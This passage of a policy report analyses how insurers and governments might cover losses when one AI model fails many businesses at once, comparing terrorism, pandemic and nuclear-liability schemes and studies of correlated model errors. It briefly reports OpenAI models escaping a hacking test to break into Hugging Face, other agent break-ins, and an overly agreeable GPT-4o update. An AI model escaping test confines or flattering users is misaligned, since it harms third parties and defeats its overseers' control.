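| 2020 bill | Its proven loss, within its policy's terms | The deductible, then 5% of losses | 95% above the deductible, until losses reached $750 billion |
| Trade groups' plan | Up to 80% of three months' costs | Nothing | Everything |
| Chubb, smaller firms | A sum based on three months' payroll | 6% of the first $250 billion, rising to 12% over 20 years | The rest, up to a total of $750 billion |
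| Chubb, larger firms | Up to $50 million | At most $15 billion, rising to $30 billion over ten years | The rest, up to a total of $400 billion |
| 2021 bill | A fixed payment, and proven losses under other policies | 5% of losses | 95% of losses, with no cap |

The 2020 bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB7011*, and none of the American plans had taken effect as of December 2023, according to GAO. By then, two of the associations behind the trade groups' plan had told GAO that they preferred forms of aid other than insurance. Meanwhile, Congress had paid businesses directly, mainly through the Paycheck Protection Program, which made $792 billion of loans and forgave most of them.

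### A German proposal and two British schemes

Munich Re, the German reinsurer, suggested that governments agree loan terms with businesses before a pandemic and release the money if one occurred. A business would know in advance how much it could borrow, and taxpayers would lose money only on loans that borrowers failed to repay. In 2023, GAO treated this as an idea that still needed closer study.

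Britain did enact two programmes, both much narrower than the American plans. Film and television producers could not get insurance against pandemic delays, so in July 2020 the government announced that it would compensate them in return for a fee. It covered the cost of delays up to 20% of a production's budget, and up to 70% if the production had to be abandoned. In September 2021 it launched the Live Events Reinsurance Scheme, which shared up to £800 million of event-cancellation risk with insurers. Both schemes began after the pandemic had started and provided cover that businesses had already found they could not buy. They suggest that a government is more likely to help one badly affected industry after an AI failure than to insure the whole economy beforehand.

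### Closure orders and withdrawn models

A one-day outage has little in common with a pandemic, because deployers soon start earning again. The two would be much more alike if a model that much of the economy depends on became unavailable for weeks or months. This could happen if the developer withdrew the model, or if a government issued an order like the one that restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026.

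Leung and colleagues reject the comparison with pandemics, as they do the one with hurricanes, because AI failures lack an outside trigger and a scale of severity. This objection is fair if the failure is a hidden defect, but weaker if a government withdraws the model, because the order has a date and specifies the product, much as a closure order specifies an industry. Withdrawal by government order would therefore need the fewest changes to a pandemic plan of all the common-mode failures.

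The two kinds of order affect businesses differently, though. A restaurant that had to close its dining room could sell takeaway meals but could not replace most of its income. A deployer can switch to another model, and many already have one ready. Its losses depend partly on how well it has prepared, so a programme that repaid 95% of them would weaken its reason to keep a backup.

Customers can also move to a competitor. If a lender's credit tool stops working, borrowers can go to a lender that uses a different model. Part of the first lender's loss is then the second lender's gain, so the economy as a whole loses less than the insured firms claim. In a pandemic, by contrast, most competitors close too. The case for using taxpayers' money is therefore stronger if the withdrawn model dominates an industry, or if the remaining developers don't have enough computing capacity for everyone who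 wants to switch.

Whether taxpayers should share the cost of a government order also depends on the reason for it. Governments closed restaurants to protect the public from a virus that the restaurants had not created, which is a good argument for sharing the cost. The same argument applies if a government withdraws a sound model for reasons of foreign policy. But if it withdraws a model because the developer neglected safety, public payments to deployers would cover losses that the developer arguably ought to pay for.

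Payments could also affect the government's own decisions. Officials might hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model if the order automatically cost the Treasury billions of dollars. Or they might find the decision easier if they knew small businesses would survive it. Under the 2021 bill, a state's closure order could have released mostly federal money, so the state would have had little financial reason not to issue one. A national AI programme would face the same problem if it let state regulators' orders trigger payments.

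### The $20 billion failure under pandemic terms

Suppose a law for AI copies the 2020 bill, and the model in the worked example is withdrawn. The 10,000 deployers are fully insured and each lose $2 million of income, for a total of $20 billion. The example assumed $8 billion of deductibles under TRIA, which sets them at 20% of premiums. The 2020 bill sets them at 5%, which reduces them to $2 billion. Insurers pay that plus 5% of the remaining $18 billion, a total of $2.9 billion. The government pays the other $17.1 billion and doesn't recover it.

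The figures below use the same 1% yearly chance of failure and 8% cost of capital as before:

| Terms | Insurers pay | Government pays | Premium per deployer if the capital backs only this failure | Premium if ten catastrophes share the capital | Expected yearly cost to others, per deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIA | $10.4 billion | $9.6 billion | $93,600 | $18,720 | $13,440, paid by commercial policyholders |
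| 2020 bill | $2.9 billion | $17.1 billion | $26,100 | $5,220 | $17,100, paid by taxpayers |
| 2021 bill | $1 billion | $19 billion | $9,000 | $1,800 | $19,000, paid by taxpayers |

Each deployer's expected loss is $20,000 a year. Under the terms of the 2020 bill, a deployer might pay as little as $5,220 to insure that loss, because taxpayers cover most of it. The last column excludes any charge for the risk taxpayers bear, so it understates the subsidy.

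A federal share of 95% makes sense only for much larger losses. Some of the insurers and reinsurers that GAO interviewed thought the industry could bear 1% to 5% of a pandemic's cost, or roughly $12 billion to $60 billion. The same capacity would cover more than half of the $20 billion failure at the low end and all of it at the high end. A programme that paid 95% of losses above $50 billion would fit those estimates better. Taxpayers would pay nothing for the $20 billion failure. If losses reached $200 billion, they would pay $142.5 billion and insurers $57.5 billion.

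The 2020 bill covered only business interruption, so a programme copied from it would not help with clients' claims over a defective model. The 2021 bill covered a much wider range of policies and, unlike TRIA, did not exclude professional liability or medical malpractice. It would be the better starting point if Congress wanted one programme for both withdrawn models and defective ones.

### Fixed payments, take-up and the government's bill

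The main advantage of a fixed payment is speed, because it can arrive within days. Ordinary business interruption claims often take months or years to settle, and the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation doubts that insurers have enough specialists to assess millions of them at once. The 2020 bill would have lacked this advantage, because each business would have had to file a claim for its own loss.

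Emergency aid can be quick too. The Paycheck Protection Program used up its first funds within two weeks of its launch in April 2020, and by mid-June it had made about 4.6 million loans. It was also run carelessly, and the agency responsible later estimated improper payments at $29 billion. Designing a programme in advance would allow more time to build in checks and would let businesses know what to expect from it.

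Paying quickly means that some of the money goes to the wrong businesses. If the trade groups' plan applied to AI and each of the 10,000 deployers had $10 million a year of payroll and other covered costs, each would receive $2 million, which is 80% of three months' costs. A deployer that switched models in a day and lost $50,000 would receive $1.95 million more than it lost, while one that lost $6 million would recover a third of its loss. The government would pay $20 billion whether the deployers' combined losses were $5 billion or $50 billion.

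One advantage of fixed payments is that they encourage deployers to prevent losses. A deployer with a good backup receives the same sum as one without, so it keeps whatever the backup saves. If insurance repaid nearly all of its proven loss instead, it would gain very little from the backup.

Low premiums would not guarantee that many businesses joined. Munich Re and two partners began selling pandemic cover in 2018 and sold one policy before COVID-19. GAO warns that businesses may underestimate the risk of a rare disaster or expect the government to rescue them. About 60% of eligible policies, measured by premium, include terrorism cover, partly because many mortgage lenders require it. Businesses would face the same pressure to insure against AI model failures only if lenders began to require that cover too.

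Congress could require insurers to offer the cover, as the 2021 bill did. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation fears that insurers might respond by no longer selling business interruption insurance, including cover for fires and storms. That seems less likely with the government paying 95% of every loss than under a mandate without public money, but an insurer with little capital might still stop.

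A small private share also gives insurers little reason to study the risk. An insurer that bears 5% of a loss gains little by finding out which model each customer uses, and under the trade groups' plan it would gain nothing. GAO reports that catastrophe models tend to be best where private insurers carry much of the risk. The government could demand the information, but it has a poor record of pricing insurance. For years, the federal flood programme charged discounted premiums without being able to work out how large the discounts were.

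Nobody appears to have proposed a pandemic-style programme for AI in any detail. Leung and colleagues mention pandemic pools only as a precedent for a reinsurance pool, and Trout uses pandemics to test how well insurers price rare disasters. The closest thing to a workable model may be the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's advice on pandemics. The committee favoured a modest automatic payment at the start, which would give Congress time to design larger aid once it knew how serious the emergency was.

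If an AI model were withdrawn, the automatic part could be a loan of the kind Munich Re suggested, large enough to keep a small deployer open while it moved to another model. Lending $200,000 to each of the 10,000 deployers would take $2 billion. If a tenth were never repaid, taxpayers would lose $200 million, compared with $17.1 billion under the 2020 bill. The deployers would still bear nearly all of the $20 billion loss, so the loans would most help businesses that were sound but short of cash.

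## The case for making AI developers fund the cover, as nuclear operators do

A backstop based on TRIA would recover most of the cost of a $20 billion failure from other businesses, and a programme based on the pandemic plans would leave most of it to taxpayers. The developer of the failed model would pay little under either. American law has long made the nuclear industry pay for its own accidents, and several proposals would treat frontier AI developers the same way.

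### What developers pay now

Developers typically limit what they owe a customer to twelve months of fees and don't guarantee their models' performance, according to CSIS, citing the broker Gallagher Re. A deployer that pays $60,000 a year for a model and loses $2 million could recover at most $60,000, or 3% of its loss. If all 10,000 deployers in the worked example paid that much, the developer would owe them no more than $600 million of their $20 billion in losses. To recover even that, they would have to show a breach of contract, which is hard when the developer never promised a level of performance.

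OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google make an exception for intellectual property, and will protect a customer against claims that, for example, a model's output infringes a copyright. CSIS notes that these promises don't cover injury, discrimination, defamation, fraud or harm that an AI agent causes by its own actions. Large companies accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers because so few companies sell frontier models.

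The caps limit claims by customers but not by third parties. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so no contractual cap limited its claim, but it also had no agreed way to get compensation. It asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper.

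Developers' own insurance would not go far either. CSIS puts OpenAI's reported cover at roughly $300 million. Split among the 10,000 deployers, that would be $30,000 each. In the press report *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, someone familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. Everyone the reporters asked agreed that the cover fell far short of the claims OpenAI might face. Copyright cases could use up such a policy before any model failed. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone cost $1.5 billion, and its insurance did not pay for all of it, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

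EconoFact, a website on economic policy, reports that some developers have considered setting aside investors' money for claims. That would give claimants a fund to draw on, but the developer would still bear the whole loss.

Anthropic warned investors in its IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026, that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

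Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from later shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how much cover insurers would sell. The dangers the filing describes, such as help with weapons and AI that operates autonomously, are also very different from a three-day outage.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover for a reactor accident. The government promised another $500 million. Congress later replaced the government's share with money from the operators, and the law now runs until 2065. For a large commercial reactor, it works like this:

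1. **The operator's cover pays for everyone.** It protects any company that might be legally responsible, including the reactor's designer and the firm that made a faulty valve. Lawyers call this channelling. Victims don't have to work out which company to sue, and after the most serious accidents they don't have to prove that anyone was careless.
2. **Private insurance pays first.** Since January 2024, each site has had to carry $500 million of it.
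3. **All operators share the next part.** If claims exceed $500 million, operators owe up to about $158 million for each of their reactors, however far those are from the accident. This is a retrospective assessment. About 95 reactors take part, so it could raise roughly $15 billion. A 5% surcharge could add about $750 million.
4. **Liability then stops.** The total comes to about $16.3 billion, and nobody owes victims more than that. Congress has undertaken to consider further help, but it would have to pass a new law to provide any.

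An operator can owe at most about $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so a full assessment would take more than six years to collect. Because victims could need the money sooner, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the reactors, can ask Congress for funds to pay claims and recover the money from operators later. It also requires operators to prove in advance that they could pay.

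Under the Act today, no federal money automatically follows when the operators' $16.3 billion runs out. The government lends and sets the liability limit, and victims bear any losses above it unless Congress acts. CSIS's description of the government as backing both private insurance and the industry's assessments therefore doesn't match the current Act.

No accident has ever required the assessments. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, well within the private cover of the time. The Act has kept insurance available for nearly 70 years, but nobody knows how well American operators would respond to a bill for $15 billion.

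### Four proposals for AI

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must, according to CSIS. Others have worked out what such a law might contain.

Trout would require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. A company can't lose more than it owns, so unless cover is compulsory, it has little reason to pay for insurance against a disaster that would bankrupt it. Trout thinks the case is strongest for accidents that harm people who aren't the developer's customers, because customers can punish a bad product by leaving. By that reasoning, deployers, who are customers, need compulsory cover less than bystanders do. But leaving may not help deployers much if, as CSIS reports, they can choose among only a few developers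 with similar contracts.

Trout completed this research before joining AIUC and without its funding.

Nuclear operators own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It pays for damage to its members' plants, which Price-Anderson doesn't cover, and can charge members extra after a large loss. An AI mutual would need the same power. If five developers each had an independent 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion failure, each would owe $200 million a year in premiums to cover its expected losses. Together they would take 20 years to save $20 billion, ignoring interest, and the chance of at least one failure in that time would be about 63%.

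*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three tiers of cover. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the government would reinsure the rarest and largest losses. The nuclear industry's pool, by contrast, covers only severe accidents. Ordinary insurers can already handle recurring losses, because these produce the data needed to set a price. A pool would be more useful for the rare failure that no single developer or insurer could pay for.

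The report by Trout and colleagues sketches a scheme closer to Price-Anderson. As CSIS describes it, the private retention would be about $500 million, and an industry-funded pool would add low tens of billions. Trout and colleagues intend the scheme for extreme events, such as attacks with biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over an AI system. CSIS instead uses their figures as a model for insuring a fault that causes losses at thousands of businesses.

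CSIS proposes that Congress prepare this kind of scheme in stages. A federal agency would first collect data on AI incidents, and state insurance regulators would identify which AI losses businesses can no longer insure. Congress would then set the size of each layer, and federal money would be used only after the industry's own. CSIS says that legislating before the data exists would create a backstop "authorized in the dark".

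The paper's opening judgments call for a backstop like TRIA, but its detailed recommendation is for one like Price-Anderson, because TRIA works in practice as a subsidy. The paper also claims that the backstop would cost nothing if it never paid out. That may be true for taxpayers, but developers would pay premiums for their private cover from the first year, and investors would take account of the assessments developers might face.

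If Congress waits for a reliable estimate of the chance that a whole model fails, it might not act until after such a failure, because incident reports may provide almost no evidence about that chance. Congress had almost no accident records when it created the nuclear scheme in 1957, and it changed the scheme as the industry grew.

### The $20 billion failure with five developers

Suppose five developers share the pool equally, the pool can raise $20 billion, and one developer's model causes the $20 billion loss. The developer at fault, or its insurer, pays the first $500 million. All five developers then pay the other $19.5 billion through the pool, at $3.9 billion each. The developer at fault therefore pays $4.4 billion in all, including any amount its insurer covers, and its four competitors pay $15.6 billion between them.

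| Total loss | Developer at fault pays | Each of the other four pays | Loss beyond the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $4.4 billion | $3.9 billion | Nothing |
| $50 billion | $4.5 billion | $4 billion | $29.5 billion |

The proposals differ most in the last column. If Congress copied Price-Anderson's limit on liability, deployers would bear the $29.5 billion. Under CSIS's version, the government would pay at least part of it.

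The scheme looks cheap for deployers. At a 1% yearly chance of failure and an 8% cost of capital, insuring the first $500 million would cost $45 million a year, even if the capital backed only this risk. The expected cost of the assessments is another $195 million a year. If developers passed all of this on to the 10,000 deployers, each would pay $24,000 a year. Private insurance would cost each deployer $180,000 a year if its capital backed only this risk, or $36,000 if the same capital backed ten catastrophe risks.

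The price is low because nobody sets aside the $19.5 billion in advance. The developers' shareholders carry the risk instead, and they will want to be paid for it. The $12,000 difference between $24,000 with the pool and $36,000 with well-spread private reinsurance comes to $120 million a year across all deployers, or about 0.6% of $19.5 billion. If shareholders wanted more than that for backing the pool, private reinsurance would be cheaper.

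Equal shares would also be hard on a small developer, since one with 2% of the industry's revenue would owe the same $3.9 billion as one with 40%. If shares followed revenue, the small developer would owe $390 million and the large one $7.8 billion. Nuclear operators similarly pay an assessment for each reactor, so a company with 20 reactors pays 20 times as much as a company with one.

Collecting the money slowly would protect developers but leave deployers waiting for compensation. If AI assessments had a yearly ceiling in the same proportion as the nuclear one, each developer would pay about $600 million a year, and the five together about $3 billion. A small deployer that had lost $2 million couldn't wait six years for its share, so somebody would have to advance the money, probably the government given the size of the sums.

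### Where the comparison with reactors holds

CSIS doubts that Price-Anderson would transfer easily to AI. The United States has roughly 100 reactors, all in known locations and regulated by one agency. Businesses, by contrast, have built AI models into millions of processes in every industry. CSIS concludes that an AI version would need new ways to certify an event and to divide the retention among developers, deployers and the companies between them.

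A reactor's closer counterpart is the model itself, not the model's uses. Price-Anderson collects money from the few companies that run reactors, though an accident could harm very many people. Frontier developers are even easier to find than reactor operators because there are fewer of them. Having many users makes claims harder to check, but doesn't make it harder to decide whom to charge. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download is a more awkward case, since it may collect no fees from the deployers and may not know who they are.

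A more important difference is that deployers affect the size of their own losses. A lender can keep a second model ready or run its whole business on one, whereas families living near a reactor can do little to limit the damage from an accident. If developers had to pay for all of deployers' losses, careful deployers would help pay for careless ones through the price of the model. A retention would reduce this problem. If each deployer bore the first $200,000 of its loss, claims in the worked example would fall from $20 billion to $18 billion.

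Price-Anderson also covers only certain kinds of loss. It compensates people for injury, property damage or loss of the use of property when a reactor's nuclear material causes the harm. It pays nothing to a factory that stops because the reactor no longer supplies it with electricity. A model outage is much more like the power cut than a release of radiation. A literal copy of the Act would therefore help patients injured by a shared defect in a medical tool, but not a retailer that lost a day's sales in an outage.

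To cover the retailer, Congress would have to make developers liable for their customers' lost income and override the liability caps in their contracts. Electricity companies rarely face liability on that scale, and developers would resist it strongly.

### Whether developers could pay

An assessment is useful only if the developers have the money when it is due. The largest ones probably would, at least for a $20 billion loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. An assessment of $4.4 billion would have taken about 3% of that. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $93.5 billion, although it had planned for existing shareholders to sell some of them.

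The same prospectus also shows why a developer might struggle to pay its share. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the money it had. A developer whose main model had just failed would lose customers, and lenders might be reluctant to help. If it went bankrupt before paying into the pool, the other four would owe about $4.9 billion each instead of $3.9 billion. They could struggle too if the same fault affected their own models. With a loss of $400 billion and no limit on the pool, each of the five would owe about $80 billion, which few companies could be sure of being able to pay.

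Japan has come closest to a real test of making nuclear operators fund the cover. Tepco, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, had ¥120 billion of insurance for the site when the 2011 accident led to claims of several trillion yen, which it couldn't pay. The government created a fund to advance the money and took control of Tepco in 2012. It also required Tepco and the other nuclear operators to make yearly contributions. The other operators had to contribute while most of their reactors stood idle for safety checks.

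An industry can repay a very large loss over many years, but Fukushima's victims depended on the government to lend the money first. Victims of an AI failure could also depend on a government loan. After a serious failure, governments might restrict competing models until their developers had tested them for the same fault, and those developers could lose revenue just as their assessments came due. A law could prepare for this by requiring developers to keep part of their share in trust or arrange a bank guarantee. Either would cost money every year and reduce the scheme's price advantage over insurance.

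### What strict liability costs the people it protects

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, raises a broader objection. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. Geistfeld argues that applying it widely makes insurance more expensive for the people it is meant to protect. The company adds expected claims to its prices, so its customers in effect buy insurance from it, when they might get the same protection for less on their own.

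Suppose a deployer expects to lose $1,000 a year from small AI mistakes, and its own insurer would charge $1,300 to cover them. If it had to claim against the developer instead, both sides would need lawyers and experts to establish what went wrong. If their fees averaged another $1,000 a year, the developer would have to raise its price by $2,000 to cover the losses and the fees. The deployer would pay $700 more for the same protection and couldn't opt out. If the developer based its prices on use, a hospital and an advertising agency that used the model equally would also pay the same amount, although a mistake at the hospital could do far more harm.

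The objection is much weaker against schemes that cover only catastrophes. These schemes would leave small mistakes to deployers and their insurers, who can handle them cheaply, and the cheaper private policy may not exist for a failure of the whole model. The objection is stronger against *Reinsuring AI*, whose industry pool would also pay for recurring losses. It would regain its strength against all the schemes if reinsurers learned to spread the risk well enough to offer the same cover for about $36,000.

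A catastrophe scheme could also avoid many of the legal costs. Deployers would claim on their own policies, which would have to cover model failures, and their insurers would then collect from the developers' pool. One dispute between insurers and developers about the cause could replace thousands of lawsuits. Congress would still have to lift the contractual caps for such events, because the caps would bind the insurers too.

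## How many users one failure would hit, and what it could cost

The worked example assumes that one failure hits 10,000 deployers at once and costs each of them $2 million. Neither number comes from a record of past failures. If a failure hit only 1,000 deployers and cost each $200,000, the total would be $200 million, which one large insurer could pay. If it hit 50,000 and cost each $10 million, the total would be $500 billion, far more than private insurers would take on. People who favour private cover and people who want a public scheme often disagree more about which of these cases is closer to the truth than about insurance itself.

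### How many businesses depend on one developer

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together are estimated to supply more than 80% of deployments, but most failures would start at only one of them. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, put their shares of business spending on language models in late 2025 at about 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. If deployers divided in the same way, a failure of everything Anthropic runs would hit about two in five of them, and two deployers picked at random would have about a 28% chance of using the same one of these three developers.

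These are shares of spending, so one bank with a huge AI budget counts for more than hundreds of small firms. The shares may also have changed since they were measured. Because each developer sells several models, a fault in one model would affect fewer customers than a failure of the developer's whole service.

Businesses that deploy different models can also depend on the same software. Trout and colleagues describe a flaw that could have leaked customer records from every AI agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce, a product for running customer service and sales. Security researchers found it before criminals did. An insurer that grouped its customers only by model would have missed that these businesses all depended on Agentforce.

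The number of deployers with a working substitute is even less certain. Trout and colleagues state that most companies that build AI applications keep a backup with a second developer, but they cite no source. Their statement is also weak evidence about the law firms, shops and clinics that buy those applications, which may not know whether a backup exists. An untested backup may not work, because instructions written for one model can produce worse results on another.

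Working backups can greatly reduce the total loss from an outage. Suppose an outage would cost each of 10,000 deployers $2 million, or $20 billion in total. If 6,000 of them have a backup that avoids 90% of the loss, they lose $200,000 each and the total falls to $9.2 billion. If only 2,000 of those backups work, the total is $16.4 billion.

Backups could also fail everyone at once. If all of Anthropic's business customers moved to OpenAI and Google on one day, and the work moved in proportion to spending, those two companies would have to handle about 83% more work than usual. Trout and colleagues point out that today's arrangements for switching models mostly help individual organisations manage their own traffic. They suggest common rules for spreading demand across developers when one fails.

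### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Switching to another developer's model helps only if that model doesn't have the same fault. Well before businesses adopted chatbots, researchers worried about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on one algorithm. More recent experiments test whether models from different companies also fail together.

The largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a public ranking run by Hugging Face, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on a Stanford ranking called Helm. For each pair of models, it measured how often they picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average was 60% on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face, compared with 33% and 13% if the models had picked wrong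 answers at random.

Using models from different companies reduced agreement on errors only slightly. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on Helm. Accurate models agreed more than weak ones, even across companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A deployer using one as a backup for the other would have gained almost no protection against wrong answers.

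Part of this agreement probably comes from the questions. If one wrong answer is especially plausible, two unrelated models may both choose it. The percentages also leave out every question that only one model got wrong, so they don't show how often a second model would have been right when the first was wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with a different distortion. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions by luck alone, so they look similar even if their errors are unrelated. The researchers' measure removes the agreement that accuracy would produce by chance:

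(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Its similarity score is 0 for models that agree no more than chance predicts and 1 for models that always agree. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise, and a different internal design did not seem enough to prevent it. If the trend has continued, the much stronger models that businesses use today may share more blind spots than those in the study.

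Newer work suggests that selecting models carefully helps modestly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. They first collected the models' answers to 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Answers that share more structure compress better as a pair. Pairs of models whose answers shared less structure made fewer of the same mistakes on all ten sets, with an average correlation of about −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Groups of five models chosen for diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The method needs only a model's outputs, so an insurer could in principle use it to check whether a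 customer's two models are really different.

Software offers a more practical test, because a program either passes its checks or fails them. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. The researchers ran several programs for each problem and accepted the majority result. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, but the share would have reached roughly 95% if the programs had failed independently. Voting achieved only 44% of the gain expected from independent failures, and less than 30% when one model had written all the programs.

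*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a more encouraging experiment, in which voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It still treats a different company name as weak evidence of independence, because developers train on much of the same public text and sometimes build on the same underlying models. It recommends measuring independence again whenever a model changes, which would be a demanding condition in a one-year insurance policy.

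The most dramatic figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between models' errors, is the least reliable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and concludes from the correlation that the three models work like a single forecaster with some noise. But each error is the model's forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, which alone produces a high correlation. If half the events happened and two models made guesses unrelated to each other or to the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 0.25, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.8.

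### What a second model is worth

Suppose a law firm has an AI model read renewal dates in contracts, and the model gets 10% of them wrong. The firm adds a second model from another developer, also wrong 10% of the time, and has a person check every contract where the two disagree. An error now gets through only if both models give the same wrong date.

If the models' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 1% of contracts. They might agree on the wrong date in a third of those cases, leaving an undetected error in about 0.3% of contracts. If instead one model is wrong half the time when the other is, and they agree in 60% of those cases, as on Helm, undetected errors rise to 3%. Comparing the two models' answers would still catch 70% of the first model's errors, which may well be worth paying for, but it would catch 97% if the errors were unrelated. The firm gets none of this benefit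 if it sends half its contracts to each model, because nobody compares the answers.

Businesses that use different models can also face claims if those models make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each employer had independently picked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got no interview. Some of those rejected were no doubt unsuitable, so some of the agreement between models was correct. But if the models shared an unlawful bias, the same applicants might have claims against all 20 employers.

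Insurers need to know the chance that a fault in one model also affects another. As before, splitting the 10,000 deployers evenly between two models, each with a 1% yearly chance of failing, halves the capital insurers need to $10 billion if the failures are independent. If a failure of one model has a 40% chance of affecting the other, both fail in 0.4% of years. That is too rare to change the capital required under the solvency standard, but the average loss in the worst 0.5% of years is $18 billion. An insurer that looked only at the capital requirement would think the split had halved its risk, although this average loss falls by only a tenth.

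No experiment has measured this 40%. The studies measure weaknesses that models have all the time, such as a kind of question they tend to get wrong. Those weaknesses should cause a steady flow of claims, which insurers can learn to price. A common-mode failure often begins with something new, such as a bad update, and one company's bad update doesn't necessarily affect other companies' models. The studies are therefore better evidence about hidden defects and attacks than about outages, which depend more on the cloud services that the models share.

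### Outages, faulty updates and a withdrawn model

Real failures have already reached very large numbers of people:

| Event | Who was exposed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI outage, December 2024 | Users of all OpenAI's services, including about 300 million people a week on ChatGPT | 4 hours 22 minutes |
| Overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, April 2025 | Up to about 500 million people a week on ChatGPT | Less than a week before OpenAI began to reverse it |
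| Faults in the systems that run Claude, August and September 2025 | Up to 16% of requests to one Claude model in the worst hour | Several weeks |
| Withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Everyone who had begun to use the model | Nearly three weeks |

None of these events is known to have caused large insured losses, which is consistent with the small number of AI claims so far. They may still have done harm, because ordinary policies would have excluded much of the damage. Nobody has published a reliable count of the businesses affected.

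Repeated outages of a few hours each could cost deployers a lot of money over a year without producing one large insurance claim. In the OpenAI outage, a newly installed monitoring tool overloaded the systems controlling the company's servers, and deployers lost access along with everyone else. The outage ended before even a six-hour waiting period would have run out, so a typical cyber policy would have paid nothing, however many sales the deployer had lost.

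The GPT-4o update reached a huge number of people, but mainly those who used ChatGPT directly. Businesses that connect their own software to a model can often choose a fixed version and test a new one before switching. If they do, a bad update doesn't reach all of them at once. Trout and colleagues add that because developers replace much of their technology every few months, a hidden flaw has less time to do damage than, say, a toxic building material that insurers discover decades later. But an insurer's information goes out of date just as quickly.

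The faults in Claude are closer to the kind of defect that could lead to liability claims. Anthropic later explained that three separate errors in its systems had made some answers worse. The first began in early August and affected fewer than 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 until a routine change at the end of the month spread it much further. Users complained for weeks while the company looked for the cause. The model was available throughout, so a deployer watching only for outages would have noticed nothing. The uneven effect also matters to insurers because a defect that affects one request in 100 might leave most deployers unharmed but cause a disaster at a few.

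The restriction of Fable 5 is the best evidence that a government can take a model away from all its users at once. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a 2026 CyberCube framework by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, reports that the model was withdrawn after three days on sale. It had launched on 9 June, and it returned on 1 July with new safeguards after negotiations with the federal government. The framework describes the withdrawal as the first time the US government directly forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model, but gives no estimate of losses.

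The 2026 restriction is better evidence of the chance of a withdrawal than of its cost. Few businesses can have come to rely on a model in three days, and most could presumably go back to whatever they had used the week before. An order against a model that had been in use for a year would be much more damaging, because thousands of firms might be competing for the same engineers and computing capacity as they moved to other models.

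The break-ins by AI agents in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, show how much harm a single failure can do, but they didn't cause losses at thousands of deployers at once.

### What CrowdStrike and NotPetya cost insurers

AI has not yet caused many users to suffer losses at once, but ordinary software has. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one by one. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

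In the NotPetya attack of June 2017, hackers working for Russian military intelligence hid malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The malware spread far beyond Ukraine and destroyed data at companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck.

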